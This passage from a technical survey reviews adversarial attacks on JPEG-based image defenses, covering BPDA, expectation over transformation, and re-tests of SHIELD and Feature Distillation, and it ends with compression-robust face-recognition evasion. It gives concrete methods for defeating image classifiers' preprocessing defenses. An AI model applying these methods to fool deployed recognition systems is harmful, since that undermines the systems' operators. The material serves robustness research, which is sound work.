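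Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021) developed *TAFIM*, a method that perturbs portraits so that face-editing models fail on them. Training at one fixed JPEG quality gave limited protection at others. They solved this by drawing a new quality between 1 and 99 at every training step.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. JPEG still gave a little protection against these attacks at the smallest perturbation budget. The next table gives the accuracy after I-FGSM.

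| Budget | JPEG in the attacker's search | No defense | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| 1/255 | None | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| 1/255 | Quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| 1/255 | All four copies | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| 3/255 | None | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| 3/255 | All four copies | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

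At one grey level, the ensemble attack, which covered all four cases at once, left 27.9% accuracy at quality 25, compared with 12.9% for the attack tuned to that quality. Even the tuned attack left more accuracy than I-FGSM did on the undefended network. At three grey levels, most of the defense's advantage was gone. Compressing at quality 25 also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about ten points. All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a search of only ten steps may have missed more effective perturbations.

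### The real codec forward, the identity backward

BPDA doesn't require the attacker to rebuild the codec. Athalye and colleagues start from the fact that a preprocessing defense T has to leave the picture looking much the same, so T(x) ≈ x. The derivative of a function that returns its input is 1, and they use this in place of the true derivative of T. In the notation of the chain rule above, the gradient at the current image x̂ becomes

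$$\nabla_x J(g(T(x)), y)\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z J(g(z), y)\Big|_{z=T(\hat{x})}$$

At each step, the attacker compresses the current image with real JPEG, decodes it, computes the network's gradient at the decoded image, and uses that gradient to update the uncompressed image. For bit-depth reduction, the attacker rounds the pixels instead of compressing the image, and the other steps are the same. Machine-learning researchers had already used this method, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks that contain rounding.

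A slope of 1 is also justified by the average effect of rounding. If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of its step, a small change to it changes the decoded value by exactly the same amount on average, as in the earlier example with a step of 34.

The BPDA attack differs from a static one only in measuring the gradient at the decoded image, which is enough to account for the codec. Suppose that raising coefficient (4,4) would mislead the network, that the coefficient starts at 0 with a quantization step of 34, and that each iteration adds the pattern at half a grey level, or 4 units. After four iterations the coefficient is 16, and the decoded image hasn't changed. A static attacker might already have stopped, since the uncompressed image may fool the network by then. The BPDA attacker continues because the network still labels the decoded image correctly.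 The fifth iteration raises the coefficient to 20, more than half a step, so the decoder returns 34.

Each of these gradients is somewhat wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 in their experiments. In their view, the extra computation does not count as protection, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

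In its general form, BPDA can use any differentiable approximation of the defense to compute gradients, but it still runs the real defense on the forward pass. For two other defenses, Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes either did not work or was many times less effective. Shin and Song successfully used their cubic approximation in both passes, probably because it stays so close to true rounding.

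Athalye and colleagues attacked all five defenses that Guo and colleagues had studied, using Inception v3 and 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a random target label. Against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, they used BPDA with the identity function. Against random cropping and rescaling, they instead averaged the gradient over many random draws. They combined both methods against total variation minimization and image quilting, which are random and non-differentiable. They report bypassing each defense separately. Against the strongest defense, the targeted attack always succeeded and accuracy fell to 0%. Under the attacks that Guo and colleagues had used, the strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

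That budget was the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered, a perturbation with 1% of the image's Euclidean length. The paper also gives it as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, but the figure is 0.005 in the table of results and 0.05 in the text. Only 0.005, about 1.3 grey levels, can be right, because pixel values don't exceed 1 and the root-mean-square change of a 1% perturbation therefore can't exceed 0.01.

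Shin and Song's ensemble attack at 7/255 made larger changes, about 2.9 grey levels by the same measure, and still failed on 31% of the pictures at quality 25. Much of that gap may come from its shorter search, which ran for ten steps, compared with at least 100 in the other attack. The coarser JPEG setting probably contributed too, since Guo and colleagues had used quality 75, where Shin and Song's attack succeeded 90.5% of the time. The two attacks also targeted different networks.

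### Choosing a substitute for the rounding

Researchers outside security also needed a differentiable JPEG and invented several other substitutes for rounding. *Content Authentication for Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2018) trained a camera's image processing to leave traces that would survive JPEG and reveal later editing. Aneja and colleagues used its sine formula, shown in the table below, in TAFIM. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021), which trains a network to recover a camera's raw data from a JPEG file, approximates rounding with a Fourier series, a sum of sine waves. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) lists an older method from image compression that replaces rounding with random noise one quantization step wide.

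The table applies five rules to the coefficient of 8 with a step of 34, so x = 0.235 and true rounding gives 0.

| Rule | Formula | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | ⌊x⌉, with the slope set to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cubic | ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³ | 0.013 | 0.166 |
| Linear | ⌊x⌉ + 0.1(x − ⌊x⌉) | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| Sine | x − sin(2πx)/2π | 0.077 | 0.91 |
| Fourier series, ten terms | x − Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ sin(2πkx)/kπ | 0.003 | −1.33 |

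The Fourier series comes closer to true rounding here than the other smooth formulas, but its slope has the wrong sign. Ten sine waves can't form a perfect staircase, so they leave ripples on the flat parts, and at 0.235 the curve is falling. An attacker who follows this slope lowers the coefficient when raising it would help, so even an accurate copy of the codec can give a poor attack.

One weakness of straight-through rounding is that the gradient can pass through JPEG unchanged. The decoder reverses the colour conversion and the DCT, so the derivatives cancel if rounding has a slope of 1 and the codec keeps its colour channels at full size. The steps listed in *MetaCloak-JPEG* meet both conditions. The gradient then carries no information about which frequencies JPEG will erase, and the attacker can learn this only from the decoded image. If the codec does shrink the colour channels,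 a differentiable copy of JPEG that includes this step has an advantage over treating JPEG as the identity, because its gradient leaves out fine colour detail that JPEG would average away.

Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, compared several complete differentiable versions of the codec and built a more accurate one. They found that earlier versions had focused on rounding coefficients and missed other limits. For example, a JPEG file stores its quantization steps as whole numbers from 1 to 255. At quality 1, the 5,000% scale would raise even the smallest luminance entry from 10 to 500, so the real encoder sets every step to 255. Shin and Song's version lacks this cap, so its steps range from 500 to 6,050. The cap applies only below quality 24, so its absence doesn't affect Shin and Song's experiments.

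The new copy adds soft versions of the missing operations. For example, its clipping keeps a slope of 0.001 instead of 0 outside the permitted range. Reich and colleagues used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error, to compare how closely each copy reproduces a real encoder. Their best version improved on the previous best by 3.47 decibels on average, which corresponds to a little less than half the previous squared error. For strong compression, the gain was 9.51 decibels, which corresponds to about a ninth of the previous error.

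Reich's master's thesis, *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (2023), gives the full results of the attacks used to test the gradients, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attacker knew the quality setting, and a real encoder compressed the finished images. The table shows accuracy after the attack, averaged over all qualities from 1 to 99 except in the last column. Budgets are in grey levels.

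| Copy of JPEG in the attacker's search | FGSM, 3 levels | I-FGSM, 3 levels | I-FGSM, 9 levels | I-FGSM, 3 levels, qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.83% | 66.83% | 66.83% | 33.36% |
| Fourier series | 53.92% | 43.44% | 39.59% | 24.42% |
| Real rounding, tanh slope | 41.48% | 25.30% | 15.03% | 14.72% |
| Shin and Song's cubic | 36.62% | 15.11% | 6.89% | 8.98% |
| Reich's copy | 36.51% | 14.39% | 6.54% | 7.97% |
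| Reich's copy, real rounding forward | 36.97% | 15.02% | 7.22% | 8.35% |

When attacks use the Fourier-series version of JPEG to compute gradients, with a budget of three grey levels, the network's accuracy is 43%. With Shin and Song's cubic version, it is 15% for the same network, codec and budget. Reich attributes the weaker attacks to ripples in the Fourier curve. The Fourier version also clips output pixels sharply, so pixels beyond the limit have no gradient.

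For attackers, the improvements since 2017 have been small. Attacks through Reich's more faithful copy of JPEG lowered accuracy by less than one point more, on average, than attacks through Shin and Song's cubic approximation, although the difference was larger at qualities 1 to 3. How closely a copy matched JPEG also did not reliably predict the strength of its attacks. The version with a tanh slope matched real JPEG better than Shin and Song's on average, but its I-FGSM attack at three levels left accuracy ten points higher. Using real rounding in the forward pass made Reich's copy more faithful but slightly weakened most of its attacks. That version takes its gradients from the soft approximations, which Reich found more effective than the usual straight-through gradient of 1.

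### When a poor copy makes JPEG look strong

Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to defeat JPEG with a much cruder approximation of it. Their attack keeps every pixel within the budget by construction, so it needs no clipping. They wrote that JPEG obviously couldn't be "modeled accurately using a differentiable function", although Shin and Song had already published such a function. Their approximation omits JPEG's blocks, DCT and quantization. It converts the image to brightness and colour channels, blurs brightness with a 3 × 3 average and colour with a 6 × 6 average, and converts the result back.

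The targeted attacks on Inception v3 used a large perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. The table gives their success rates after JPEG compression at several qualities.

| JPEG in the attacker's search | Quality 80 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Blurring as a stand-in | 20.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Using a blur as the stand-in for JPEG made practically no difference. Both weaken fine detail, but the blur does so by a fixed proportion, while JPEG's effect depends on the pattern's strength. A 3 × 3 average reduces the (4,4) pattern to a ninth of its strength, so a pattern of ±5 grey levels falls to about ±0.6. JPEG at quality 75 erases the pattern at ±2 but only reduces it to ±4.25 when it starts at ±5. A search that relies on the blur therefore cannot find the strength at which a pattern begins to survive JPEG.

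Addad and colleagues also ran the attack against a defense that was itself a 3 × 3 average. They could therefore put an exact copy of the defense in front of the network, and the targeted attack succeeded 95.4% of the time with a budget of only 4 grey levels. The network was the same as in the JPEG test, so the weak results against JPEG came largely from the poor copy of JPEG. Images tuned to the blur succeeded only 3.2% of the time when the defender didn't use it. Adding the losses with and without the filter raised this to 99.9%, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time when the defender did filter. Shin and Song's ensemble works on the same principle.

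Addad and colleagues concluded from their JPEG results that a defender should look for a transformation that simple functions approximate poorly. JPEG doesn't meet that description, since Shin and Song's cubic approximation had already given a targeted success rate of 82.9% at quality 25, with a budget of 9 grey levels instead of 16.

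## JPEG defenses redesigned after the first attacks, 2018 to 2021

Shin and Song's attack and BPDA had defeated ordinary JPEG. From 2018, researchers tried to make compression harder to attack by choosing the quality at random, redesigning the quantization matrix, or replacing JPEG with JPEG2000. Several also retrained the classifier on compressed images. If such a defense scores better, the compression may be removing more of the perturbation, the randomness may keep the attacker from knowing what the network will receive, or the retrained network may differ from the one the attacker used.

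### SHIELD: a random quality for each block

Das and colleagues published SHIELD in February 2018, the same month that BPDA appeared. SHIELD adds randomness to their 2017 ensemble. It divides each picture into 8 × 8 blocks and compresses each block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four copies of a ResNet-v2 50, each retrained on pictures compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label.

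A 299 × 299 picture has about 1,400 blocks, so the number of possible combinations of block qualities has 870 digits. Das and colleagues expected this to make the compression hard for an attacker to estimate. They also argued that mixing qualities keeps detail in some blocks while removing the perturbation from others.

SHIELD was tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had the weights of the original ResNet but didn't know about the compression or the retrained networks. The table gives the accuracy, with FGSM and I-FGSM limited to changing each pixel value by at most four grey levels.

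| Defense | Clean | C&W, L2 | DeepFool | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 10.29% | 9.78% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95% | 74.37% | 74.41% | 52.52% | 44.00% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.32% | 67.34% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
| 3 × 3 median | 71.05% | 70.44% | 70.42% | 60.09% | 51.06% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.85% | 71.88% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

The SHIELD abstract states that "our approaches" eliminate up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of grey-box attacks. Both figures measure how much of the accuracy lost to DeepFool the defense restored. Plain JPEG at quality 100, without randomness or retraining, achieved the 98%, and SHIELD's own figure is 94%. In the grey-box test, the attacker had the network that the defender used. In the black-box test, the attacker had only the original network, from which the defender had retrained the others. The attacker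 was static in both tests.

JPEG compression at quality 100 removes almost nothing from an image, so its success as a defense shows how fragile the DeepFool and C&W images were. Guo and colleagues had strengthened such images by scaling up the perturbations, but Das and colleagues declined to do so because it would violate the attacks' optimization criteria.

FGSM is a harder test, and compression alone achieved most of SHIELD's gain against it. JPEG at quality 20 raised accuracy by 37 points, compared with 41 for the full defense. SHIELD's advantage was larger on clean images, where it was 4.4 points more accurate than quality 20 alone.

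Randomness gave no visible benefit against these attacks. A vote of eight retrained networks, each receiving the picture at one fixed quality, reached 59.86% accuracy against the same FGSM attack, slightly more than SHIELD. Das and colleagues preferred SHIELD because it needs only half as many votes. They also tested random block quality without retraining, on adversarial images made for one network and shown to two others, and it beat a fixed quality in only one of eight comparisons. These attacks did not take the compression into account, and randomness is meant to hinder attacks that do.

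### Averaging over the random draws

An attacker can't predict which qualities SHIELD will draw, but can look up the list it draws from. The attacker can therefore search for a picture that fools the network on average over the possible draws. If t is one random version of the compression, the gradient for this search is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[J(g(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x J(g(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(g(t_i(x)), y)$$

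In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker compresses the picture n times with fresh random draws, computes a gradient each time and averages the gradients. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* that this works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Averaging tends to cancel the effects of individual draws and leave what they have in common. The random error shrinks with the square root of n, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. The attacker still needs a differentiable approximation of JPEG's rounding for each draw.

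At qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, the quantization steps for coefficient (4,4) are 170, 85, 54 and 27. Suppose the coefficient starts at zero and the attacker adds the pattern from the earlier examples at ±5.5 grey levels, which raises it to 44. The decoder then returns 0, 85, 54 and 54 at the four qualities. If the defender draws the quality at random, the pattern vanishes in a quarter of cases, but the average decoded value is 48, slightly more than the 44 the attacker added. At ±11 grey levels, the pattern survives whichever quality the defender draws.

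Picking a random JPEG quality for each block helps the defender less than the huge number of combinations suggests. Each picture has about 350 blocks at each quality, so the overall effect on a perturbation covering the whole picture varies little from one draw to the next.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends the same averaging in its review of another randomized defense.

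### The re-test of SHIELD

Cornelius (2019) tested this kind of attack in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. He used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG to get gradients through the rounding step. The majority vote of the four networks also has no useful gradient, so he replaced it with the average of their raw scores. To handle the randomness, he averaged over ten versions of the whole picture, nine compressed at qualities from 10 to 90 and one uncompressed, without needing to reproduce SHIELD's mixture of blocks.

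The attack used PGD, limited to changes of at most 16 grey levels, and targeted the label the network ranked least likely. Of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, SHIELD labelled 2 correctly and gave the attacker's label to 994. Cornelius also attacked the parts of SHIELD separately. Every system in the table compresses its input with random block qualities, and the attacker has the system's weights.

| Network behind the random compression | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's label |
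|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-v2 50 | 69.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Retrained at quality 20 | 52.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Retrained at quality 80 | 58.6% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| SHIELD, vote of four | 62.8% | 0.2% | 99.4% |

Random compression, retraining and voting each failed to preserve useful accuracy at this budget. Retraining also made the single networks less accurate on clean images in this test.

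SHIELD did better when the attacker lacked its weights. Cornelius computed single-step attacks on the ordinary ResNet, again averaging over compression levels, and passed the images to SHIELD. SHIELD's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 21.9%, but it never produced the label the attacker chose. Retraining therefore protects against an attacker who has the wrong network. For comparison, Cornelius cites a network trained on adversarial images that kept 47.1% accuracy.

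Part of this protection disappears if the attacker trains similar networks. Cornelius attacked three of SHIELD's four networks together and tested the images on the fourth. The fourth gave the attacker's chosen label 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% when the attack used a single network. For the three-network attack, the rate ranged from 8.7% on the network for JPEG quality 20 to 41.9% on the one for quality 80.

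The re-test also uncovered a mistake in the original experiments. SHIELD's evaluation code cropped every image to its centre, and the attacks hadn't allowed for this. Adversarial images that worked against Cornelius's own version of SHIELD failed against the published code until he switched off the cropping. According to Cornelius, the SHIELD team confirmed in private correspondence that much of the reported robustness came from the crop. The figures in the first table may therefore overstate how much random compression and retraining helped, even against a static attacker.

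The August 2019 revision of the re-test reports a lower success rate for targeted attacks than the earlier version, though SHIELD's accuracy collapses in both. An attacker with full knowledge of SHIELD cut its accuracy to 1.7% but obtained the chosen label only 64.3% of the time. The targeted success rate fell to 48.9% when the four networks were trained from scratch. Networks that start from the same weights probably share more of their mistakes, so one perturbation fools more of them.

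The first version of the re-test used no budget smaller than sixteen grey levels, which is twice the largest budget in the original tests, so its results don't show how SHIELD would fare against an informed attacker limited to two or four levels.

Other defenses added much more randomness. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly selected operations in random order, drawn from ten groups that include JPEG, added noise and swirling. *DRIFT* (2025) tested BaRT and plain JPEG against adaptive PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a perturbation size of 4/255. Accuracy was close to zero for both defenses on all four networks.

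### Feature Distillation: quantization steps for networks

In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) kept JPEG's procedure but changed its quantization matrix. They measured FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies, which contradicts SHIELD's assumption that attacks mainly add high frequencies. If this finding holds, JPEG's standard matrix is poorly suited to defense, because it coarsely rounds the high frequencies that carry fine texture but leaves most of the perturbation in the low frequencies that carry broad patterns.

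Their first step was to work out how coarse the rounding has to be. A perturbation of at most ε grey levels per pixel can change a DCT coefficient by at most 8ε. If the original coefficient is a multiple of the quantization step Q, rounding removes the change whenever

$$\tfrac{Q}{2} > 8\epsilon, \quad \text{or} \quad Q > 16\epsilon$$

The second stage limits the damage to clean pictures. Liu and colleagues measured how much each coefficient varies across ordinary photographs, reasoning that networks learn most from those that vary most. They gave the 15 most variable coefficients a quantization step of 20 and the other 49 a step of 30. In standard JPEG at quality 50, the luminance steps run from 10 to 121, so the new matrix is much less coarse for the finest texture and coarser for the broadest shapes.

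Coefficients in an ordinary photograph are rarely multiples of 20 or 30. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed that the camera round them to such multiples by compressing the picture with the new matrix before an attacker can alter it, and that the defender compress it again afterwards. This could suit a closed camera system, but not a website that accepts pictures from strangers. The guarantee also covers only small changes. A step of 20 removes every change below 1.25 grey levels, but an attacker can get past it by brightening a whole block by two levels.

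Liu and colleagues measured "defense efficiency", the network's accuracy on attacked pictures after the defense has processed them. The main tests used 100 pictures that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. Against six static attacks on MobileNet, defense efficiency averaged 3.5% without a defense, 21.33% with JPEG at quality 90, 56% with the one-pass version and 91% with two passes. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 69.5% to 68.5%.

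They then tested the one-pass version against BPDA, using the attack's published code with Inception v3 and 100 iterations. They do not report a perturbation budget for this test.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature Distillation, steps 20 and 30 | 77% | 10% |
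| Feature Distillation, steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
| Feature Distillation, steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

The abstract claims about 60% accuracy against BPDA for a loss of about 1% on clean pictures, but no row of the table has both. The version that loses one point on clean pictures has 10% accuracy under attack, and the version with 60% under attack loses four points on clean pictures. The last row still compares well with JPEG at quality 75, which has the same accuracy on clean pictures and 0% under attack.

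Whether the 60% would hold up depends on the missing perturbation budget. With the tripled steps, a pattern confined to a coefficient that starts at zero needs about ±3.8 or ±5.6 grey levels to survive, depending on the step. An attacker limited to smaller changes has to find coefficients near a rounding boundary, and 100 iterations may be too few. The JPEG results also suggest that the attack was weak. At quality 10, BPDA left 45% accuracy. Reich's later attacks through a differentiable JPEG left about 8% at qualities 1 to 10 with a budget of only three grey levels, though on a different network. Liu and colleagues concede that their method is "not completely immune" to BPDA.

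### Later tests of Feature Distillation

Two other groups ran BPDA against Feature Distillation, with very different results. Qiu and colleagues found that the defense kept about 40% accuracy after 50 iterations. Zhang and Gao, in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, ran the attack for 1,000 iterations against Inception-v4, and accuracy fell to 2%. The networks and settings differed, but the longest attack reduced accuracy the most, as expected if the defense mainly slows the attacker down.

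Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, attacked Feature Distillation without using any gradients from the defended system. Their attacker has some or all of the training pictures and can get the defended network's labels for them. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels to imitate the defended network and its compression together. The attacker then creates adversarial images against the substitute and submits them to the defended network. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, Feature Distillation did roughly no better than an undefended network, a failure that missing gradients can't explain.

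Liu and colleagues reported 81% accuracy for one pass and 99% for two in their own black-box test. Their attacker couldn't query the defense, so the substitute model couldn't be trained on its outputs.

Qiu and colleagues tried to strengthen Feature Distillation by combining it with random distortions that move or drop pixels. They reasoned that BPDA's identity approximation fails when the processed image differs greatly from the original, pixel by pixel. They report that targeted attacks combining BPDA with EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds. But the defense may look strong only because the identity is a poor approximation of it, as JPEG did when Addad and colleagues approximated it with a blur, and an attacker could use a better one. Qiu and colleagues hoped that others would design attacks adapted to their method.

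### JPEG2000 and training with noise

JPEG2000 replaces JPEG's block-by-block DCT with a wavelet transform, which represents the image at several scales and doesn't need to divide it into blocks. At high compression, it distorts images less than JPEG and leaves no block edges. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 images with Inception v3. The tests covered FGSM and I-FGSM but no adaptive attacker. The table shows accuracy with both formats at the highest compression the software allowed.

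| Compression | FGSM, 5 levels | FGSM, 10 levels | FGSM, 20 levels | I-FGSM, 15 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| JPEG | 47.5% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 22.9% |
| JPEG2000 | 63.4% | 52.3% | 42.8% | 51.1% |

At maximum compression, JPEG2000 was clearly better than JPEG, but it also compressed further, to about 5 kilobytes per picture instead of 9 to 11.5. When Aydemir and colleagues adjusted both formats to the same peak signal-to-noise ratio, JPEG2000 did better in nine of sixteen comparisons and worse in six, with one tie. Its advantage at maximum compression may therefore come from discarding more information rather than from using wavelets.

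Aydemir and colleagues partly recognized a flaw in their matched comparison. They measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio against the attacked picture, so the ratio is high only if compression preserves the perturbation. At 31 decibels, the root-mean-square change to the pixels is only about 7 grey levels, too little to remove an FGSM perturbation of 20. Accuracy at that setting was 28% for both formats, barely above the 26.6% without compression.

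In 2021, Zhang and Gao combined a redesigned JPEG with retraining and an ensemble of networks. They applied the DCT directly to red, green and blue because they found that JPEG's colour conversion reduced accuracy. To choose the quantization steps, they compared how much each coefficient varies in perturbations and in clean photographs. They chose a step of 16 for low frequencies, where the photograph dominates, and 50 for the rest. They then fine-tuned copies of the network on compressed pictures with added random noise and averaged the predictions of five networks, including the original.

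The full system kept 64.8% accuracy against static I-FGSM at four grey levels, close to its 66.5% on clean images. Feature Distillation kept 53.3% and JPEG at quality 75 kept 50.0%, but neither used retrained networks or a vote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new matrix.

Zhang and Gao tested their system against an adaptive attack, BPDA, which reduced Feature Distillation to 2% and JPEG to 1% but left their system at 60%. They credit the five networks, arguing that BPDA would have to find one differentiable function that approximates five different compression steps at once. But an attacker could approximate each network's compression step separately and average the five gradients, much as Cornelius averaged over SHIELD's four networks and ten versions of the picture. Zhang and Gao describe no such attack, so their 60% may reflect the limits of the BPDA attack they ran.

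## Perturbations that survive an unknown compressor, 2018 to 2026

Most of the attacks on JPEG described so far were built for a known quality setting or a short list of them. Someone who posts a picture online doesn't know which settings to expect, because the website re-encodes the upload at its own quality setting and anyone who downloads the copy can compress it again. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) measured Facebook's compression using 3,000 ImageNet pictures scaled to 256 × 256. The quantization tables in the downloaded files showed that Facebook had compressed most of the pictures at quality 92.

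Quality 92 is mild, with a quantization step of 11 for coefficient (4,4). When the original coefficient is a multiple of the step, a pattern confined to it must exceed about ±0.7 grey levels to survive. At quality 50, the same pattern must exceed ±4.25. A perturbation that barely survives Facebook can therefore disappear when someone saves the picture again at a lower quality. Researchers have tried to address this by using only broad patterns, writing the JPEG file's coefficients directly, and searching for the quality that the compressor uses.

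### Perturbations made of broad patterns

JPEG's quantization steps are smaller for low frequencies than for high ones at almost every quality, so an attacker can use low frequencies without knowing the setting. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested how much this restriction helps. They applied the discrete cosine transform to the whole 299 × 299 perturbation, kept only the n × n lowest frequencies in each colour channel and transformed the result back. The mask stayed in place during the search, so the attack followed the gradient

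$$\nabla_\delta J(x + \mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta),\, y)$$

With n = 128, the mask keeps 18.3% of the frequency components. The finest remaining wave repeats about every 4.7 pixels, a frequency between those of columns 3 and 4 in JPEG's quantization matrix. At quality 50, the luminance quantization steps range from 10 to 29 through row 3 and column 3, and reach 121 elsewhere.

A smaller search space might make an attack more efficient whichever frequencies it contains. Sharma and colleagues tested this with three other masks, which kept as many components as the low-frequency mask but took them from the middle frequencies, from the high frequencies or at random. The low-frequency mask always did better.

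The experiment tested low-frequency perturbations against the four best defenses from a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Each defense preprocessed images before passing them to networks, at least one of which was adversarially trained. One defense used median smoothing, and the others used a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, and geometric changes such as rotation. None used JPEG, so the results are only indirect evidence that low-frequency perturbations survive JPEG compression.

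Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of a single adversarially trained network, computed the perturbations on that network alone and tested them on 1,000 images. They allowed perturbations of up to 16/255 when aiming for any wrong label and 32/255 when aiming for a chosen one. Averaged over the four defenses, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than those with no frequency restriction. The low-frequency perturbations succeeded equally often with and without the winning denoiser. Those with the lowest frequencies also pass through a median filter almost unchanged.

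On an undefended network that the attacker knew, perturbations restricted to low frequencies succeeded less often than unrestricted ones. They also transferred no better between undefended networks.

They are also easier to see. RBC Borealis, the research institute behind the work, describes perturbations with n at or below 128 as perceptible at 16/255 in its summary, although people still recognize what the picture shows. Sharma and colleagues reported that unrestricted perturbations of the same size were imperceptible. JPEG makes this trade-off hard to avoid because the patterns it preserves best are mostly those that viewers would notice if they were removed, and viewers also tend to notice when they are added.

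Low frequencies also help attackers who can't compute gradients and have to query the target with one trial image after another. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) reports that restricting the search to low frequencies cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four. The attack got past defenses that transform the image, even when the attacker knew neither the network nor the defense.

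### Face recognition after compression

In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) designed perturbations for people who want to stop face recognition systems from matching the portraits they share. They first tried a plain frequency mask on ImageNet, computing FGSM perturbations on a ResNet-18 and testing them on a ResNet-50. Removing the highest frequencies made the attack more successful after JPEG at quality 50 but less successful without JPEG.

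They therefore left the perturbation unrestricted and changed the network that supplied the gradients. An adversarially trained network responds less to fine noise, so its gradients contain more low frequencies. But face recognition also depends on middle frequencies, most of which JPEG preserves. To include both, Zhang and colleagues combined the gradients of a strongly adversarially trained face network, f₁, and a more mildly trained one, f₂:

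$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x [L_{f_1}(x, x_e) + 0.6\, L_{f_2}(x, x_e)]\big)$$

xₑ is the recognition system's stored picture of the same person, and the attack uses the loss L to make the two pictures look like different people. The formula shows the one-step version, but the experiments mostly used ten steps.

The table gives success rates on 3,000 pairs of portraits from LFW, a standard face collection, with perturbations limited to 16 grey levels. The target was a network the attacker had not used, though it was trained on the same collection of faces. LowKey and APF are earlier face cloaks whose designers did not account for JPEG.

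| Method | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable JPEG at quality 75 | 72.30% | 73.87% | 70.10% |
| Differentiable JPEG at quality 50 | 73.60% | 73.83% | 72.20% |
| Low-frequency mask | 68.00% | 70.70% | 67.57% |
| LowKey | 83.41% | 80.70% | 78.70% |
| APF | 91.90% | 90.42% | 89.61% |
| Low and middle frequencies | 96.87% | 96.26% | 95.86% |

JPEG compression had little effect in this test. At quality 50, LowKey lost 4.7 points, APF lost 2.3 and the new method lost 1.0. The new method already led before compression, so its advantage comes mainly from perturbations that transfer better between networks. Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks designed for JPEG did worse than attacks designed only for a high success rate.

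The large budget and the easy goal probably explain much of this. Any failure to match counts as a success, and a budget of 16 grey levels is enough for many patterns to survive JPEG at quality 50. When Zhang and colleagues halved the budget to 8, the success rate of one version of their attack on nine face recognition networks fell from 80–96% to 20–69%. Against Face++, a commercial recognition service, their best version succeeded 73–74% of the time at the full budget and APF 65–68%, with or without JPEG.

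Impersonation is harder, because the system has to match the attacker's face to one particular victim. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attempted it in *Improving the JPEG-Resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, changing pixel values by at most 10 grey levels. At every step of I-FGSM, they halved the picture's width and height, moved the pixels of the small picture along the gradient and enlarged it again. The enlargement spreads each change over neighbouring pixels, which removes the finest patterns. The next table shows the attack's success rate on 1,000 pairs of portraits against IR152, a face network the attacker hadn't used.

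| Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 40.3% | 35.3% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
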